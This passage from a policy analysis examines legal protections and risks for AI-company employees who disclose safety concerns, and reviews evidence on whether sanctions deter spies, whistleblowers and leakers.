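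Employees on work visas also risk having to leave the country. An engineer on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. The Labor Department has 180 days to act on her complaint before she can take her case to court. The bill doesn't mention immigration status, and a company could threaten her by reminding her who sponsors her visa.

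Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or when the danger is serious and imminent, much as the EU directive does. They propose letting the government fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's $10,000 penalty. They would also ban agreements that discourage reports, because the bill's rule against waivers doesn't stop a company from giving employees an intimidating contract.

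Employers have a legitimate interest in limiting these protections, because a broad law might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets and call the theft a safety warning. Bullock and Arnold think the bill mostly avoids this problem by protecting reports about danger only when they go to managers or officials. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts, but the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets, section 1833(b), requires a suspected violation of law. If an engineer gives an agency a trade secret to prove a danger that breaks no law, her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect it.

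Security is a more serious concern than disgruntled staff. A report that explains how to steal a model's weights would be useful to a thief, and the bill would let an employee send it to any of the 535 voting members of Congress without requiring a secure channel. Congress could require security instructions, as it does for intelligence whistleblowers, but the dispute over the complaint against Tulsi Gabbard shows how such instructions can delay a report. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, as enacted, addresses part of the risk by exempting employees' reports from the state's public records law.

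Organised opposition to SB 53 targeted the bill as a whole. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the state chamber of commerce and two technology associations wanted amendments. Anthropic supported it. Bullock and Arnold found no substantial industry resistance to the federal whistleblower bill in mid-2025, and noted that even some libertarian commentators liked California's version.

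### One document, five recipients

Suppose an engineer on the safety team of a large, privately held AI developer in California has a ten-page test report. It shows that the company's new model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that users can easily get past the safeguards. In an attached email, an executive tells the team to leave the result out of the safety report the company is about to publish.

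The email greatly changes her legal position. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so hiding the result is probably a violation as well as a danger. Section 1102.5 therefore also applies, and it isn't limited to people in safety jobs. If the company had published the result and released the model anyway, a colleague outside the safety team might have no protection.

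| Recipient | Main sanctions she risks | Protection under current law |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Dismissal, demotion, exclusion from a share sale | SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| The state attorney general | The same, plus a lawsuit over her NDA or trade secrets | SB 53, section 1102.5, and immunity under section 1833(b) |
| A member of Congress | The same as for the attorney general | Section 1833(b) probably; SB 53 and section 1102.5 less clearly |
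| A reporter | Dismissal and a lawsuit; prosecution is unlikely | No whistleblower statute; a public-policy defence at best |
| A competitor | Dismissal, an injunction, damages, and up to 10 years in prison | None |

Giving the report to her manager breaches neither her NDA nor trade-secret law if the manager is allowed to see it. But the manager may have helped hide the result. She could use the anonymous channel instead, though if only six people have the report, the company may easily guess who complained. Her protection under SB 53 also depends on proving why the company acted against her, which is hard if it says she was part of a general layoff.

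The attorney general is probably her safest choice outside the company. An NDA can't lawfully prevent the report, and section 1833(b) protects her from trade-secret claims if she meets its conditions. She should still send only what she needs to show the violation.

An employee who goes to Congress has less certain protection, because SB 53 covers reports to "a federal authority" without saying whether a single senator counts. Section 1102.5 protects reports to government agencies and information given to a public body conducting an investigation, so she would be safer answering a committee's questions at a hearing than emailing a senator unprompted. The federal bill would explicitly protect reports to members of Congress, as New York's section 740 already does.

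If an AI developer's employee goes to a reporter, the company can fire her and sue, and she would have to persuade a court that the public interest outweighs her promise of confidentiality. A prosecutor would struggle to charge her with stealing trade secrets, because the Economic Espionage Act requires an intent to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner. California's protections for reporters may also make her harder to identify. A colleague in the developer's Paris office could have a defence under the EU directive if he had already told the authorities and they had done nothing, or if the danger was imminent.

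No whistleblower law protects the engineer if she gives the report to a competitor, even if she hopes the competitor will fix the same flaw in its model. If she knows the report will help the competitor and hurt her employer, a prosecutor has most of what a trade-secret case requires. Companies can exchange warnings about common dangers, but an employee needs her company's permission to send one on its behalf.

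Disclosing the same ten pages could therefore send her to prison or give her a legal right to keep her job, depending on who received them. Disclosure to the reporter is the hardest case, because current US law gives her little protection even if her warning is accurate and was ignored in every official channel.

### Company policies, dismissals and resignations

Some developers make promises that go beyond the law. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation, offers staff an anonymous hotline and confirms that they can report to government agencies. In 2025, Anthropic's safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge of the policy, and promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers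 to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

SB 53 now requires large developers to have an internal reporting channel and to tell covered staff about their rights, but it does not require them to publish their whistleblowing policies. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages publication and calls for no retaliation against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks. Published policies help job applicants and outside lawyers compare companies, but they don't show how a company handles a complaint. The company also decides, at least at first, whether it has broken its own promise not to retaliate.

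The dispute over OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive in January 2026 shows the limits of whistleblower policies. She had objected to a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content and had raised concerns about children's safety. Even if SB 53 covered someone in her job, an adult mode is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law, such as one protecting children. The facts remain in dispute, so the case does not prove retaliation.

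People who resign can speak without fear of dismissal. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter warning that the world was in peril. The same week, OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in the *New York Times* that she had quit over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025 after telling colleagues that its economic research was turning into advocacy.

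None of the four is known to have published a confidential document. They gave opinions and described disagreements, which an NDA usually allows but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid. Hitzig could criticise OpenAI in a national newspaper partly because the company had dropped its threat to cancel the equity of critics like Daniel Kokotajlo. But someone who resigns loses access to the evidence, and readers can't easily tell whether a general warning is based on a failed test or a difference of values.

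The public resignations were mostly about advertising, military work and company culture, which SB 53 was not written to cover. Employees with evidence of a catastrophic risk may be using the law's confidential channels without outsiders knowing. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The summary will not include complaints that stayed inside a company.

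## Evidence on whether sanctions change who discloses

California's yearly summary will count people who reported a danger, but it can't count those who considered reporting one and kept quiet. Studies of spies, whistleblowers and journalists' sources have the same gap, because they mostly describe people who disclosed information.

### Americans who spied

The US defence department's personnel security research centre keeps a database of Americans who passed secrets to foreign states or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used it to study 209 people. Courts had convicted most of them of espionage or a related crime. Others had defected, died or received immunity, but the evidence against them was clear. Only seven were leakers, while 186 had committed classic espionage, passing national security information to a foreign government. Herbig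 grouped them by when they began spying.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| New spies per year | 2.1 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| Money as only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause as only or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
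| Prison sentence of ten years or more, including life | 51% | 51% | 33% |

Fewer people did not start spying when prison sentences were longest, which suggests that long sentences were not the main deterrent. About half of those who began spying in the 1980s received ten years or more, the same share as before, but new spies appeared at more than three times the earlier rate. After 1990, sentences became shorter and the number of new spies fell.

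This doesn't prove that severity is irrelevant, because much else changed. The Soviet bloc was the intended recipient in 83% of attempts by the earliest group and only 13% by the latest, so the main customer for American secrets had largely disappeared. Sentences also became shorter partly because prosecutors increasingly charged people with acting as unregistered foreign agents, a charge that requires less evidence about the defendant's state of mind than the Espionage Act does.

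Of the 209 people, 54 were stopped before they had passed anything and 56 spied for at least five years. Herbig welcomes the fall in long spying careers, but the data may overstate it. Someone who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 is missing from the data, whereas investigators had decades to find people who began in the 1960s. The figures also measure how long people spied, which can be shorter than the time it took to find them.

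Many of the spies judged the risks and rewards badly. Money was the only or main motive for about half of them, but 94 of the 172 whose payments are known received nothing, often because investigators stopped them before they were paid. Only four made $1 million or more. At least 58 began by contacting a foreign embassy, although the press had widely reported that the FBI watches embassies.

Brian Scott Orr, a computer engineer at an air force laboratory, retired after losing his access to secret work and took sensitive data about military satellites with him. He sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China, and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. He probably did not think arrest was likely when he accepted that price. A longer maximum sentence would probably not have deterred him, but knowing more about how the FBI catches people might have.

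### Thirty whistleblowers and what they feared

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, the researchers used interviews and news reports to work out what had encouraged and discouraged the whistleblower.

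At least 26 of the 30 acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten also had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Their motives differ greatly from those of Herbig's spies, partly because the two studies looked for different kinds of people. Resentment appears in both groups, though. An engineer angry about a lost promotion might sell a secret or report a crime, so her motive alone doesn't show which law she should worry about.

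| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social pressure | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Worry about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Fear of the law was clearly present in only five cases, far fewer than fear of retaliation or social pressure. The fear of retaliation was realistic. At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and at least six lost their jobs unfairly.

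Everyone in the sample reported the wrongdoing, so the table includes only fears that failed to stop someone from reporting. It therefore cannot show that legal threats hardly matter to whistleblowers. If such threats silenced almost everyone who took them seriously, a study of people who spoke up would also find few who feared the law. Beri and Baker collected some information about colleagues who stayed silent, but it was too sparse to publish as data.

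The sample is also skewed towards famous cases. Only four people in it sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, are well known because investigators identified them. A whistleblower who reported quietly and kept her job would probably not appear on either list.

Half of the 30 first reported inside their organisation, but at least 25 made their last report to someone outside it. Beri and Baker note that larger studies have found the same shift. The shift is weak evidence that sanctions push people towards outside recipients, because someone whose manager ignores a warning may report outside even if nobody has threatened them.

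### How often large groups lose a secret

Another approach is to ask how often secrets known to many people come out at all. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so is

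φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate, so the chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt).

To estimate p, he used three scandals that insiders exposed:

- PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which lasted about six years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it.
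- The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for about 25 years. He counted 6,700 people.
- Misleading forensic work at the FBI, which continued for six years after the bureau knew of the problems. He counted 500 people.

He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. This gives a yearly p of about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI laboratory.

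With 1,000 people and the PRISM rate, φ is 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1,000, or 0.0041. After ten years, L is 1 − e^(−0.041), or 4%. With 10,000 people, φ is 0.040 and L after ten years is 33%.

| People who know | Rate used | Chance of exposure in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | PRISM | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10,000 | PRISM | 3.9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | FBI laboratory | 20% | 89% |
| 10,000 | FBI laboratory | 60% | Over 99% |

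The range is too wide to be much use for predicting what will happen to any particular secret. The formula also understates the chance of exposure, which matters at high rates. φ is already the probability of exposure within a year, which is 91% for 10,000 people at the FBI rate, but the formula treats φ as a rate and gives 60%. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different error, which affects only groups whose size changes over time.

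A bigger problem, raised in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022), is that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. Leaving those out makes p too high. Grimes accepts that this is possible but thinks his high head counts more than make up for it, because counting everyone at the agency as knowing about PRISM makes p too low. If only 300 people knew, p would be about 100 times higher. Both errors are real, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

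Hagen adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret within the profession. Snowden took extraordinary risks, so his case is poor evidence of what an ordinary employee would do.

Bletchley Park is a useful check on Grimes's leak rates because he did not use it to estimate them. If about 12,000 people knew of its codebreaking in 1945, they had a 25% chance, at the PRISM rate, of keeping the secret for the 29 years until Frederick Winterbotham's book. At the FBI laboratory's rate, the chance was less than one in a billion. The staff's silence therefore fits the lower PRISM rate but not the FBI rate, although most of them knew only a small part of the secret.

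These results don't measure deterrence, because the model has no term for punishment and p combines deliberate disclosures with accidents. The model also counts only public exposure, so an engineer who quietly sold a secret to a foreign state would leave L unchanged. The model does suggest that an organisation can greatly reduce its risk by telling fewer people. At the PRISM rate, whatever the legal penalties, cutting the group from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the ten-year risk from 33% to 4%.

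### Leaks before and after 2009

The rise in American leak prosecutions from 2009 is the closest thing to a test of harsher enforcement. Investigators identified 14 suspects in leak cases referred from 2005 to 2009, and Herbig reports that none of those cases led to an indictment. The Obama administration then prosecuted roughly a dozen people, more than all previous administrations since 1945 combined.

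The crackdown on leaks that began in 2009 does not appear to have quickly made them rarer. Agencies sent the Justice Department about 37 leak referrals a year from 2005 to 2009 and about 39 a year from 2009 to 2015. Snowden's disclosures, among the largest ever, came four years into the crackdown.

Referrals are a poor measure of leaking, however, because they depend on how willing agencies are to report leaks. POGO found that referrals fell in Obama's last two years, after the Justice Department had encouraged agencies to deal with leaks internally. When they rose under Trump, Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, suggested that agencies might be responding to the president's complaints by referring leaks they would once have ignored. Referrals are also a poor guide to the size of leaks. One of the very few that the State Department made between 2007 and 2019 came after WikiLeaks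 began publishing more than 250,000 cables from Manning.

Even a perfect count of leaks would not isolate the effect of prosecution. During the same years, agencies began to log what their staff opened and printed, encrypted messaging became common, and one person became able to copy a whole archive. News events also affect the number of leaks. A former CIA official told POGO that leaks about the Russia investigation were commonplace in 2017, and without the investigation there would have been less to leak.

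A better test would compare employees who faced tougher enforcement with similar employees who did not. Economists could do this for trade-secret law because US states changed their rules at different times. The Espionage Act applies to the whole country, so there is no obvious comparison group.

### What journalists say about their sources

Journalists can describe changes in their sources' behaviour that do not appear in official figures. Human Rights Watch, working with the American Civil Liberties Union, interviewed 46 journalists, 42 lawyers and five current or former senior officials for *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014). The journalists said officials had become much less willing to talk than a few years earlier, even about unclassified matters or their own opinions. Stories took longer to report, and some journalists published fewer of them. Journalists also took more precautions,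 such as encrypting messages, using disposable phones or meeting sources only in person.

The journalists blamed a combination of mass surveillance, leak prosecutions, programmes to detect disloyal staff, and rules against unapproved contact with the press. It is impossible to tell from the interviews how much was fear of prison and how much was fear of being found out. Both organisations were campaigning against the surveillance, and the journalists were reporting second-hand on what their sources thought.

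A more sudden change followed the FBI's search of Hannah Natanson's home in January 2026. Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, had invited federal workers to contact her through Signal and sometimes received hundreds of messages in a day. In Nieman Reports' *A Tip Line, a Crackdown, and a Chilling Effect* (2026), she said that the tips had "completely dried up" and that she had published no original reporting since January 9.

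Natanson's sources had a special reason to stop writing to her, because agents had taken the devices she used to reach them. She had also moved to a job writing longer narrative stories. Some of the people who stopped writing to her may have gone to other reporters, in which case the search reduced leaks overall by less than it reduced leaks to her.

Other reporters' accounts are more mixed. For *Journalists say unprecedented FBI raid on reporter’s home will have ‘widespread ramifications’* (2026), the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, interviewed more than a dozen reporters and editors about three months after the search. Six said their sources seemed warier. One Washington reporter had lost longtime sources who did not want to risk their security clearances and livelihoods. But a few national security reporters noticed no difference,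 and several journalists described sources who were angry rather than frightened.

Seven of those interviewed said they were relying more on face-to-face meetings or handwritten notes. This is stronger evidence than their impressions of other people's fear, because they were describing their own behavior. The sample is still small, and reporters whose sources had disappeared may have been more willing to take part.

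### Two years in Britain, ten in America

Most offences under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 carry at most two years in prison, although the Media Law Resource Center's *The Press and National Security* notes that courts can also impose an unlimited fine. The main American leak offences carry up to ten years per count. If longer maximum sentences strongly deterred leaking, British officials should leak more than American officials with similar access.

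Britain seems to have no equivalent of the American referral counts, so the two countries' totals can't be compared. Even if both governments published them, the comparison would be misleading because far more people in the United States have access to secrets.

British prosecutors also don't have to prove damage when they charge intelligence staff, so a British official might face a shorter sentence but a higher chance of conviction. British law gives journalists less protection than the First Amendment does. Harsh laws may also be a response to leaking, since a government that suffers many leaks has more reason to threaten heavy penalties. A country with harsh laws and frequent leaks would then seem to show that harsh laws fail, even if it would have had more leaks without them.

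### Fewer disclosers, different disclosers or more careful ones

Sanctions could reduce the number of people who disclose, change which people do it, or change whom they tell and how carefully they hide.

The best evidence that sanctions reduce the number of disclosures is that negative employer reviews, which are lawful speech, rose after three states limited NDAs. No study shows that tougher punishment has reduced classified leaks, spying or the theft of trade secrets. Reporters' accounts make it likely that some sources stop talking, at least for a while, but they are not good evidence that fewer secrets reach the press overall.

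Sanctions plausibly also change who discloses. An official with a mild concern, who has a clearance and a mortgage to think about, has more reason to hold back than one who is angry or has already accepted the risk. A reporter who covers the federal government told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that sources had already come to terms with the risk. If cautious people stop disclosing first, those who still disclose will be more determined and harder to deter. But no study has compared the people who disclosed before a crackdown with those who disclosed after it. A growing share of the spies Herbig studied acted from loyalty to another country or cause, but the collapse of the Soviet Union explains that trend at least as well as sanctions do.

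The third claim has the most support, mainly for precautions. Journalists described the same changes in 2014 and 2026, after different events and under different administrations. The study of NDAs also supports the claim, since workers became less likely to hide details about themselves once the law protected them. People take precautions to avoid detection, but they would have little reason to hide if discovery carried no penalty. The evidence that sanctions change whom people disclose to is weaker. *The Atlantic* cited more than two dozen confidential sources in an April 2026 article about Kash Patel, the FBI director, who denies its allegations and has sued. According to the magazine, some of the sources had been afraid to use official whistleblower channels because of how he treated people he considered disloyal.

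Sources can offset a heavier penalty by taking more care to avoid being traced. Suppose a government doubles the usual sentence for leaking from two years to four, and sources respond by meeting reporters in person, which cuts their chance of being traced from 10% to 5%. If one traced source in ten goes to prison, the expected sentence for leaking is about a week both before and after the change.
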